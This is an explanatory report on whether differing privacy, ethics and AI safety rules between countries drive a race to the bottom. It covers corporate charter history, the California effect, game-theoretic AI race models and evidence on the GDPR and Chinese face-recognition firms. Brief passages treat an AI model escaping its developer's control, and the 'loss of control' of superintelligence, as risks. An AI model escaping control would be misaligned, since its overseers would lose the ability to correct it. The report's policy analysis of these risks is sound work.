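# Privacy and Ethics Rules Across Countries and the Race to the Bottom in AI Safety

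## What a race to the bottom is and which rules are in question

In a race to the bottom, competitors lower their standards step by step because each fears losing to those with lower standards. The competitors may be governments, which write the rules, or companies, which decide how much care to take beyond what the rules require. Scholars have applied the idea to company law, taxes, wages and pollution, and more recently to artificial intelligence (AI). Countries differ in how much they restrict the use of personal data, the conduct of research and the uses of AI. A common fear is that developers in permissive countries will move faster, stricter countries and companies will lower their standards in response, and AI will become less safe everywhere.

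Regulatory competition is a broader term than "race to the bottom". It means that governments set their rules partly to attract or keep business, which may make the rules looser or stricter. Regulatory arbitrage is when a company places an activity where the rules on it are loosest, as cruise lines do when they register ships in countries with few labour laws. This can happen without any government changing its law. A race to the bottom begins only when other governments respond by loosening their own rules.

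### Company charters in the United States

The idea of a race to the bottom comes from American company law. A company gets its charter from one state, which collects fees and taxes in return, but it can do business in other states. In the nineteenth century, states used charters to keep companies small. New York, for instance, capped the capital of business corporations at $2 million until 1881 and at $5 million until 1890. New Jersey instead let companies own shares in other companies, which made the holding company possible, and let them do all their business outside the state.

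Justice Louis Brandeis described how states competed for corporate charters in his partial dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*, a 1933 Supreme Court case about a Florida tax on chain stores. The opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, uses New York as its main example. New York loosened its law in 1890, after companies had begun to take out charters in New Jersey. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, reasoning that the company would otherwise go there. New York loosened its law again later that year, but companies still left. New Jersey chartered 1,336 companies in the first seven months of 1899, and New York revised its law again in 1901. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," Brandeis wrote. He explained that the industrial states gave way because they did not want to lose all the revenue and control that came with chartering.

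New Jersey later tightened its law under Governor Woodrow Wilson, and Delaware became the leading home for large companies. The law professor William Cary attacked Delaware's position in a 1974 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, which described a race for the bottom and called for national standards. Writers often credit Brandeis with the phrase, but he wrote of "laxity", and the word "bottom" came from Cary.

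How much of a race there was remains in dispute. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argued that the main pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government, which takes over the big issues or threatens to. Most companies without a Delaware charter stay with the state where they have their headquarters, and few other states try to attract companies from elsewhere. If Roe is right, a higher authority can restrain a race, but countries have no such authority above them. Moving a charter also cost almost nothing, which may not be true of moves in other industries. New York's comptroller complained in 1899 of great corporations with their real headquarters in New York and "a nominal office elsewhere". An AI developer would pay much more to move its data centres and engineers.

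### The California effect

Strict rules can also spread from one place to another. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, because other American states adopted California's strict car emission standards.

*Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) explains how strict product standards can spread from one country to another. When a large, rich market is closed to products that fail its standard, foreign manufacturers who want to sell there redesign their products. Making one version is cheaper than making two, so they have a reason to sell the stricter version at home as well. They may then lobby their own government to adopt the standard, since it would raise costs for domestic rivals who have never had to meet it. In the 1980s, German carmakers already built cars for the stricter American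 market, which strengthened Germany's push for tighter emission limits across the European Community.

Perkins and Neumayer then tested the idea on developing countries and found that those exporting cars and car parts to countries with stricter emission limits tended to have stricter limits themselves. This is only an association, and they chose the car industry partly because they expected the effect to be especially strong there. Earlier statistical studies had mixed results. One study of 48 countries linked openness to trade with tighter limits on lead in petrol, while several studies of 24 mostly European countries found an ambiguous link or no link between trade and environmental policy.

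*Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a collection of essays that grew out of Vogel's book, goes further, claiming in its abstract that virtually all scholars who have examined the race to the bottom dispute it. The collection comes from the side of the debate that supports the California effect, and its essays report continued differences between countries as well as movement towards stricter rules. It does at least show that trade does not automatically lead to a race to the bottom.

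Two complications matter for AI. The first is that the California effect depends on rules about products, which a country can enforce by turning goods away. An inspector can measure a car's exhaust, but can learn much less from a finished AI model about whose data its developer used or how carefully the developer tested it. The second is what trade scholars call regulatory chill, in which governments keep their existing rules but hesitate to tighten them, so it would not show up in a count of repealed laws.

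The Brussels effect is closely related to the California effect. It occurs when companies follow a strict market's rules worldwide because they want to sell in that market, whether or not any other government changes its law.

### From a race to AI to a race to regulate it

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha applied these ideas to AI in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* (2021). China's 2017 plan, the European Union's 2018 strategy and a 2019 American executive order all set leadership in AI as a goal. Smuha argued that this "race to AI" was setting off a second race, to regulate it. Governments believed that people would not take up a technology they distrusted, and that the first country to write the rules would gain an advantage.

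The argument about going first closely resembles the California effect. Country A adopts new requirements, and its companies learn to meet them. Companies from country B that want to sell in A must meet them too, at a cost that their purely domestic rivals avoid, so they press B's government for similar rules. B then copies A's requirements, and its domestic companies have to catch up with competitors that have already absorbed the cost. Governments had the EU's data protection law in mind as the model.

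The hope that competition will produce good rules goes back to the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described towns competing for residents through their local policies. Smuha drew five conditions for a good outcome from the later literature and checked each against AI:

- Governments must be free to set their own rules. For AI they are.
- Information about how well different rules work must be easy to get. In practice it is opaque to anyone without a team of specialised lawyers.
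- Governments must be able to change course quickly. A union of 27 member states seldom can.
- Moving between jurisdictions must be cheap. Moving AI talent, capital and infrastructure is not.
- One country's rules must not do much harm to others. With AI they might.

She concluded that the basic conditions were doubtful and noted that empirical evidence was lacking. But the cost of moving weakens both the case for a race to the top and the threat to leave, on which a race to the bottom depends.

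Smuha argues that a government normally has reason to stop AI from harming others because its own citizens would suffer too. That reason disappears when a system is meant only for use abroad, as with cyber-attacks or meddling in foreign elections. It also disappears when the government does not regard the result as harm, and Smuha gives privacy as an example.

Smuha used "bottom" for a situation in which the pursuit of AI leaves people unprotected from its risks, and "top" for one in which people have appropriate protection and also enjoy the benefits. She added that where a country places the bottom and the top depends on its values and constitution. So a government can repeal a useless paperwork requirement without moving towards the bottom, and counting rules is a poor way to measure a race.

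In 2021 Smuha judged that the feared race to the bottom had not fully materialised. Countries were publishing ethics guidelines, and in 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and then the G20 had endorsed common principles. These were voluntary, so they are weak evidence of what governments do once rules cost money. She also warned that countries seeking agreement might settle on the least that any of them would accept.

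### Three kinds of rule

Smuha's standard was "trustworthy AI", an EU expert group's term that covers privacy, non-discrimination, transparency and technical robustness. Much of the public argument about a race also groups these together. Separating three kinds of rule makes the argument easier to test, because a country can be strict on one and lax on another.

Privacy law consists of rules on collecting, using and sharing information about identifiable people. The best-known example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires an organisation to have a legal ground for using personal data. One ground is consent. Another is legitimate interest, which allows use without consent after the organisation has weighed its own interest against people's rights. AI developers often rely on legitimate interest for training, although KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes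 that this has been legally contentious. Privacy rules and AI safety rules can differ in strictness within one country. Japan's general AI law of 2025 contains no penalties, but its privacy regulator is to gain the power to order surcharges for certain serious violations affecting more than 1,000 people, according to Mondaq's *Amendments To The Act On The Protection Of Personal Information Promulgated*.

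Ethics rules require ethical review of research and ban or limit particular uses of a technology. Examples include a ban on scoring citizens by their social behaviour and a requirement that a committee approve experiments on human subjects. The United States requires this approval for most federally funded research on people, but it has no general federal privacy law.

AI safety rules concern serious harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. They apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable general AI models. A developer's safety practice is what it does to prevent serious harm: testing, safeguards, security, monitoring and holding back models. Many companies publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when they find them. A safety floor is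 the minimum level of safety that the law requires. The EU's AI Act sets one for the most capable general models, but it exempts military AI, including from its bans on particular uses.

A government that lets developers train on medical records without consent has loosened its privacy law, but it has not let them skip testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Anyone who infers weaker safety from weaker privacy has to show how the two are connected.

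### The claim as a chain

The fear of a race to the bottom in AI safety supplies that link through a series of causes and effects:

1. Looser rules on data, research or uses give developers an advantage in speed, cost or capability.
2. Developers move to the permissive country, or rivals already there gain ground.
3. Governments of stricter countries loosen their own rules to keep up.
4. Companies cut their safety practice.
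5. The resulting AI systems are less safe.

The chain can break at any step. Extra personal data may add little to a model that has already learned from much of the public internet. A developer may stay in a strict country for its engineers and customers. A government that fears falling behind may offer subsidies instead of loosening its rules. A company may keep testing because it fears lawsuits, and if it does drop some tests, they may be ones that never caught anything. Even if each of these five steps had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, all five would hold only about one time in three. The 80 per cent is illustrative, since nobody has measured these chances.

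Companies competing with each other may cut back on safety practices even if no law changes, so stable laws do not prove that safety is secure. Governments also loosen rules for domestic reasons, such as a change of ruling party or complaints about paperwork. A looser law is evidence of a race only if fear of losing to other countries helped cause it.

How well outsiders can check any of this depends on visibility, meaning how much they can learn about a project's capabilities and safety practice. Outsiders rarely know exactly what data a developer used, so they cannot say what advantage looser rules gave it. They may not learn that a company has moved sensitive work abroad or shortened its tests. A government's public reasons for changing a law may differ from its private ones, and a dangerous flaw in a secret system may stay unknown until it does damage. Secrecy can also intensify the race,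 because a government that cannot see a rival's project may loosen its rules to match an advantage that does not exist.

The table shows the rules as of December 2026, but two of its entries are subject to change. EU governments have agreed a negotiating position on easing the GDPR for AI training, but KIberblick stresses that the change is not yet law. Japan has enacted a limited exemption from consent that may cover AI development. The main provisions should take effect by mid-2028, according to Mondaq's *From Consent To Accountability*.

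| | Privacy law | Ethics rules | AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Strict general law | Bans on listed AI uses, military exempt | Binding floor for the most capable general models |
| United States | No general federal law; state laws vary | Review of most federally funded research on people | No general federal floor; duties in some states |
| China | Strict for companies, wide access for the state | Mandatory review of sensitive research | Security checks on public services, chiefly for content |
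| Japan | General law, with looser consent rules pending | Research guidelines, few bans on AI uses | Mostly voluntary guidance |

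## How a race can lower safety, and what happens when only one side is regulated

Researchers cannot rerun the development of frontier AI with more or less competition to see whether developers become less careful, so most of them use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game-theoretic model can show the conditions under which competition would lower safety and whether a rule that binds only one competitor would help, but it cannot show that a race is under way.

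### A simple model of a race

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. No other team finishes, so only the winner's safety level matters. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

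A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it, where e is enmity and runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The follower can win only if its safety is more than D below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the follower can therefore win with a safety level just under s − D. That is also the follower's expected payoff, since success is worth 1 and disaster is worth 0. If the follower holds back, the leader wins and the follower can expect s(1 − e). So the follower will undercut the leader whenever

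s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader anticipates this and, to stay ahead, sets its safety at D/e, or at 1 if D/e is greater than 1. The result is an equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60 per cent.

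The follower loses this race, but its willingness to cut corners forces the leader to cut them too. Adding teams raises the risk because it usually narrows the gap between the best two. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average disaster risk of 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to place a real developer on the capability and enmity scales. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk was lowest when no team knew anyone's capability, including its own.

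### A safety floor on one side

Armstrong and colleagues did not include regulation in their model. This report extends the model by adding a safety floor f, measured on the same scale as s.

Suppose the floor applies to the leader alone, because the leader's country regulates and the follower's does not. A floor of D/e or less changes nothing, since the leader already meets it. A higher floor stops the leader from defending its position. The follower sets its safety just under f − D and wins. The winner's safety used to be D/e and is now f − D, so the rule reduces the risk only if

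f − D > D/e, which is the same as f > D(1 + 1/e).

Any floor between D/e and D(1 + 1/e), where D is the lead and e is the enmity, makes a disaster more likely. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, that range is 0.2 to 0.4.

If the floor applies to both teams, the follower cannot reduce its safety below f. The leader can then raise its own safety to f + D and still win, so the result is safer than the law requires. The table shows the results for a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1.

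| Safety floor | Winner | Winner's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 on the leader only | Follower | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.9 on the leader only | Follower | 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.3 on both | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 on the follower only | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |

The strict rule on the leader alone gives the lowest risk in the table, but a self-interested government would not adopt it. The leader's expected payoff is 0.2 with no floor, 0.5 with a floor of 0.3 on both teams, and zero with a floor of 0.9 on the leader alone, because the rival then wins and enmity is 1. A leading country therefore has reason to support a rule that covers everyone and resist one that covers only its own developers, even when the one-sided rule would make the world safer.

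A country whose developers are behind can lower the risk by regulating them, and in this model it gives up nothing because they would not have won the race anyway.

A large lead does not protect a country that regulates alone. When enmity is 1 and the lead is more than 0.5, no safety floor on the leader alone reduces the risk. Even if the law required complete safety from the leader, the follower would have to give up so much safety to overtake it that the risk would be higher than before.

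These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one winner, that second place earns nothing from its own work, and that the smallest advantage decides the race. If second place earned something from its own work, a follower would have less reason to gamble. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, so the example is close to a worst case.

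The model also assumes that more safety always reduces speed, at a fixed rate. Some precautions may barely slow development, and testing can reveal faults that a developer would have had to fix anyway. If each unit of safety reduced speed by half as much, the leader in the example would choose a safety level of 0.4 without any law, so a legal minimum of 0.3 would make no difference.

### When rules help and when they backfire

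In the floor example, more safety is always better for the world. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) also counts the benefits of speed. In its model, developers race in pairs through a series of steps towards a large prize. A developer can follow safety precautions, which cost money and time, or skip them and move faster by a factor v. A developer that always skips them has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Over time, developers copy the strategies that have earned the most.

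When the prize is large and close, whether regulation helps depends on two thresholds. If all developers skip the precautions, they reach the prize v times as fast but have a probability p of losing it. As a group, they therefore do better by being careful when v(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/v. But developers who copy one another will come to take precautions only when p > 1 − 1/(3v). This threshold is higher because a careful developer always loses the race to a reckless one.

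If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, developers as a group gain from taking the risk, and a rule against it lowers their welfare. Above 78 per cent, they become careful without a rule. Regulation helps between the two thresholds, where developers would all be better off if everyone were careful, but competition makes them reckless. This middle range grows with more competitors, because it becomes more likely that at least one is reckless.

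Han and colleagues, however, found that careful developers tend to do well in races where the prize is far away and developers depend mainly on income from each step of development. Where the risk is low, developers can be too careful for the group's good, and the useful policy is to encourage risk-taking.

Welfare in these calculations is the competitors' average payoff. Han and colleagues found the same thresholds for the short race when competitors share the damage from a setback, but harm to people outside the race would change those thresholds. A group of companies may accept a 30 per cent chance of losing an investment, but the same chance of a disaster that kills bystanders would be unacceptable. The low-risk range is therefore a reason not to over-regulate ordinary products, but it has little bearing on the dangers that AI safety rules are meant to address.

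A regulator also has to know which range of risk it faces, and early in a technology's life it usually does not. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a policy that would work without this knowledge. In their model, punishing all unsafe development lowered welfare when the risk was low. They then let developers promise each other to take precautions, with punishment only for those who broke the promise. Either the other developer or an outside institution imposed the punishment, which slowed the offender down. A developer could refuse to promise and take risks without penalty, but developers willing to commit could then stop being careful when racing against it. This arrangement worked well at every level of risk in the short race. Countries would need a way to detect broken promises and someone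 willing to punish them, which is hard without an authority above the countries.

Weak rules can also backfire when no one is racing. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a company that builds a general AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. The general company invests in safety, the specialist adds to it, and they share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Because these companies are partners rather than rival countries, the results bear only indirectly on international competition.

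In their simplest example, the final product has a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. A floor of 0.49 on the specialist alone lowers it to 0.49, because the general company knows that the specialist must reach the floor and so does less itself. A lower floor can reduce safety further. If the two companies split the revenue equally, their formulas imply that a floor of 0.38 brings final safety down to 0.38. The general company's contribution falls from 0.25 to zero, and the specialist provides all the safety. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in this simple version of the game, some weak floor on the specialist lowers final safety for any fixed division of revenue in which both companies get a share.

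Floors on both companies can have the opposite effect. In the same example with equal shares, floors of 0.5 for the general company and 1 for the specialist double the final safety level and raise each company's payoff by a third. Both companies would have liked to invest more, but without a legal requirement neither could trust the other to do its part.

The floor on the race leader fails for another reason: the unregulated rival can overtake. Still, in both models a moderate floor does harm when it covers only one party and good when it covers both. This supports wide coverage but does not by itself favour weaker rules.

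### Leaders, laggards and well-connected developers

Under the assumptions of Armstrong and colleagues, an unregulated race is most dangerous when the competitors are nearly equal, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a case in which closing the gap lowers the risk. In its model, two states learn about a risky technology over time, and each can deploy it at any point or wait until it understands the technology better. A laggard that has little chance of winning, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, does not deploy a risky version unless it catches up. A capable laggard that badly wants to avoid defeat deploys a risky version while it is still behind. If it catches up, the shared risk falls because it no longer needs to gamble.

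A rule that slows only the leading country could therefore lower or raise safety. It might bring a rival that is far behind close enough to start taking risks with safety, or let one that is close behind catch up and become more careful. Predicting the effect requires knowing how far apart the two countries are and how much each fears the other's success, and outsiders can only estimate both.

Stafford and colleagues also found that when safety research makes a dangerous version of a technology somewhat safer, a state that had been holding back may decide to deploy it. Economists call this risk compensation, and it can cancel some or all of the research's benefit, or even outweigh it.

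Safety depends on the number of competitors as well as the gap between them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because each reasons that it would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway and may as well try to win.

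The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too. The floor example is consistent with this, because the follower also becomes more careful. Without a rule, the follower has to set its safety at zero to keep up the pressure, but when the law holds the leader at 0.3, the follower can win with 0.1. Overall risk still rises because the follower now wins, and it is less careful than the leader was. Whether a one-sided rule makes the world safer depends on how much it changes each side's chance of winning.

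*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) offers a more hopeful result for one-sided rules. It applies the race model of Han and colleagues to networks where most developers have few connections and a handful have many. Unsafe development was less common in these networks than when every developer had the same number of connections, and regulation was necessary under a narrower range of conditions.

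Cimpeanu and colleagues then made the best-connected developers always follow safety precautions. In a short race where safety was better for the group, this sharply reduced unsafe development among the rest. In a long race, fixing only the single best-connected developer as safe often led all the others to develop safely too, even in a population of 1,000.

This works because developers copy successful neighbours, and a well-connected developer earns a lot by competing in many races at once. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, the uneven networks behaved much like even ones. A government trying to overtake a rival has little reason to copy the rival's caution, and frontier AI has far fewer than 1,000 developers. The result therefore seems more relevant to ordinary AI companies that learn from one another than to competition between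 great powers.

### When a pause is in a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) challenges an argument often made by critics of a halt to advanced AI, that no country would stop while its rival continued. It models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. In the model, if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure the researchers based on expert surveys. Pausing removes the risk but makes a state less likely to win if its rival races.

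In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is no worse than total defeat when enmity is at its maximum. Roussel and colleagues allow a disaster to be much worse, since they set the value of a safe win at 1 and let the harm from losing control of the AI be any number, even one far above 1.

Their formulas can be worked through for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology:

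- If losing control costs less than about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- Above about 8.9, each state would pause even if the other did not.

If losing the race safely is still worth 0.3, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Sharing the benefits of AI would therefore make a pause easier to sustain.

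When one state is clearly ahead, it can be a stable outcome for the leader to pause while the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion", and it is the closest case in their model to regulation on one side only. With a lead of 0.2 on their scale and a penalty of 2 for losing control, the leader still wins about 62 per cent of the time after pausing, and the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 6 per cent.

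In the floor example, by contrast, a moderate one-sided rule raised the risk. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues fix the risk of racing at 15 per cent, so a laggard cannot become more reckless to win. Under that assumption, a one-sided pause can never increase the total risk. If real laggards can keep cutting corners, the pause's benefit would be smaller and might disappear.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments may be getting closer to the point where a pause makes sense. They cite open letters, opinion polls, international summits and new government safety institutes. These are signs of growing concern, but they do not measure how much harm any government thinks a loss of control would do, which is what matters in the model. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it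 is safe and the public supports it.

In the middle range, where each side will pause only if the other does, the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies whose technology could cause a disaster that permanently ends the profits of both. When the danger is high compared with the profit from going further, each prefers to stop if the other stops too. But each may suspect that its rival would never stop. If they trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both are willing to stop.

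The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does not assume a single winner. Two companies earn profits continuously, and each earns more as it advances and less as its rival advances. Safety research progresses at a steady rate, and there is danger only when the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. Either company can pause and resume development at any time.

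If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, they race only as far as safety research has reached, then advance at its pace. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can sustain itself. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint more likely, while hidden capabilities make it less likely.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, countries could show restraint without any law or treaty, provided they thought the danger was high enough. But the companies in the model care only about their own lost profits, so they would keep racing if the risk seemed low to them, even though it could be far too high for everyone else.

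### An experiment with 338 people

Theorists have to assume how competitors behave, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing what the other would choose.

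A safe choice moved a participant forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

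Each unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback, which would take away everything the player had earned in the task. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A player in the 60 per cent group who chose unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction, and people often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. The researchers later added a 10 per cent group to test their model's prediction that differences would be clearer at lower risk. They found no significant direct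 difference between that group and the others from the second round on.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. The clearest was that, among participants who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the rival had just made one. People who started with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later, though this link was weaker in the fullest analysis.

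The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction.

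The researchers had not registered these later analyses in advance, and they warn that the associations do not prove cause and effect. The findings fit the idea that one competitor's recklessness spreads to others. They also suggest that making unsafe development riskier for the developer may not be enough to stop it. But the participants were members of the public playing for small stakes, and their setbacks hurt nobody else. Every participant also had a rival under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how people behave without competition, or when only one side has to play safe.

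## Whether looser privacy law gives developers an advantage

The race-to-the-bottom argument starts with the claim that looser rules give developers an advantage in speed, cost or capability. Looser privacy law could do this because AI systems learn from data, much of the useful data describes people, and developers can collect more of it when they don't need permission. Economists have tested parts of this reasoning on face recognition, online advertising and mobile apps, but have done much less work on the general models that frontier developers build.

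### Why countries might compete on privacy

Four months before the GDPR took effect, Goldfarb and Trefler argued in *AI and International Trade* (2018) that more data improves predictions, but each addition helps less than the one before. Accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so a company needs four times as much data to halve its error. A typical error of 10 per cent with 1 million records would fall to 5 per cent with 4 million and 2.5 per cent with 16 million. A company that already has plenty of data would therefore gain little from a law that let it collect more.

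Rare cases are an exception. Google has argued that having more data than Microsoft gives its search engine no real advantage, since Microsoft also has billions of searches to learn from. Microsoft replies that it sees some queries only two or three times, so Google, with more users, can answer those better. If people choose a search engine for how well it handles unusual searches, more of them will use Google, which will give it still more data.

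Goldfarb and Trefler argue that lax privacy law may help a country's AI companies in trade, as lax labour or environmental law can help its factories, because young companies tend to grow in their home market first. If AI companies also benefit from being close to one another, the whole industry could settle in the country with the loosest rules. Governments would then have a reason to compete by loosening their privacy laws, and Goldfarb and Trefler describe a race to the bottom as a possible result.

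At the time, American trade negotiators treated strict Canadian privacy rules as a disguised barrier to American companies and wanted Canada to weaken them. Goldfarb and Trefler thought weaker rules would eventually help Canada's AI industry at the expense of America's. They acknowledged that strict rules could increase the supply of data, because people share more with companies they trust, but judged that the evidence so far suggested the opposite.

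### Police cameras and face recognition in China

The best evidence that extra personal data helps an AI industry comes from China. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition software companies and linked them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. A company that analyses street-camera video for the police can use that video, or an algorithm trained on it, to build commercial products such as software that tracks shoppers through a store.

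A police contract brings money, reputation and contacts as well as data. To separate the effect of the data, Beraja and colleagues compared companies with police contracts in areas with different numbers of cameras. They called a contract data-rich if the area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. Over the three years after their first contract, companies with data-rich contracts released an estimated 1.9 more commercial products than they would have with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20 per cent on their earlier output. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.8 to 2.9 products. These companies also released 2.9 more products for government use, so police work had not displaced their commercial work.

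The companies with data-rich contracts were older and better funded, which could have explained the difference, but the two groups' output had followed the same trend before the contracts. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues controlled for each company's earlier productivity, the value of its contract and the wealth of the area, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai. They mainly measured output by the number of software releases, which is a poor indicator of how well the software worked.

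The study shows that the data was valuable, but it does not measure the effect of a looser privacy law, because all these companies operated under the same national laws. A country with strict rules for companies could still give them access to its public records. Goldfarb and Trefler give the example of Ontario, whose government holds health data on 14 million people and could in effect subsidise local AI companies by giving them privileged access. Beraja and colleagues leave open whether surveillance states have an advantage in AI generally.

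### What China's privacy law requires

The police contracts predate China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021 and limits how companies can use personal data. A company needs a legal ground to use personal information, most often consent, and the law has no general ground of legitimate interest like the GDPR's. Companies may make reasonable use of information that is already public unless the person objects. They normally need separate consent to use sensitive information, such as faces, medical records and people's movements.

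Serious violations can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its previous year's turnover. In July 2022 regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan under this law and two others on data and network security. Since August 2023, developers offering generative AI to the Chinese public have also needed consent or another legal ground for any personal information in their training data.

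State bodies are far less restricted. They do not need consent to handle personal data when their legal duties require it, and they do not have to inform people if doing so would hinder their work. If they break the rules, their superiors tell them to correct the problem, and no independent regulator supervises them. The GDPR does not cover national security or most police work, but under separate EU rules, independent data protection authorities supervise the police.

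Under the privacy law, images from cameras in public places may be used only for public security unless the people in them separately consent to another use. This appears to bar a company with a police contract from using police video to build software for shops, though it is less clear whether the ban covers an algorithm already trained on the video. Face recognition rules that took effect in June 2025 exempt research and algorithm training, but the privacy law still applies to both. Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials enforce that law against companies that work for the police.

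Loose rules at home can also make developers lose access to data from abroad. Chander and Schwartz, in *Privacy and/or Trade*, found that more than sixty countries outside the EU now assess whether other countries' privacy laws are good enough for personal data to be sent there. A country that weakens its law may fail those assessments.

Some countries also restrict data leaving their territory, which can hold back foreign developers. Sun and Trefler (2023) estimated in *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade* that AI increased an app's foreign users more than tenfold on average. The effect was half as large in countries, mostly autocracies, that strongly restricted cross-border data flows. A government can therefore collect a great deal of data while strictly limiting how foreign companies use it.

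### What happened to companies under the GDPR

The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU as well as European companies. An American developer with European users is therefore subject to it, which reduces the advantage of being based in a country with looser privacy law. If loose privacy rules help companies, the GDPR should have hurt European ones, but the law's reach makes this harder to measure because researchers struggle to find similar companies that it does not affect.

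*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares companies that used data centres only in Europe with companies that used them only in the United States. It draws on a large cloud-computing provider's records for 37,304 companies. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26 per cent less data than comparable American ones and did 15 per cent less computing.

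The researchers then estimated how much the law had raised the cost of data. Companies cannot easily replace data with computing. The researchers estimated that if data becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to computing, companies reduce their ratio of data to computing by only 3 to 4 per cent. The fall the researchers observed therefore implied a large rise in the cost of data, of 22 per cent on average and 28 per cent for software companies.

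The effect on total costs was much smaller. Data accounted for only 23 per cent of the combined cost of data and computing, and companies also pay for staff, buildings and equipment. Demirer and colleagues estimated that the GDPR raised total variable costs by about 0.6 per cent for software companies and 0.1 per cent for manufacturers.

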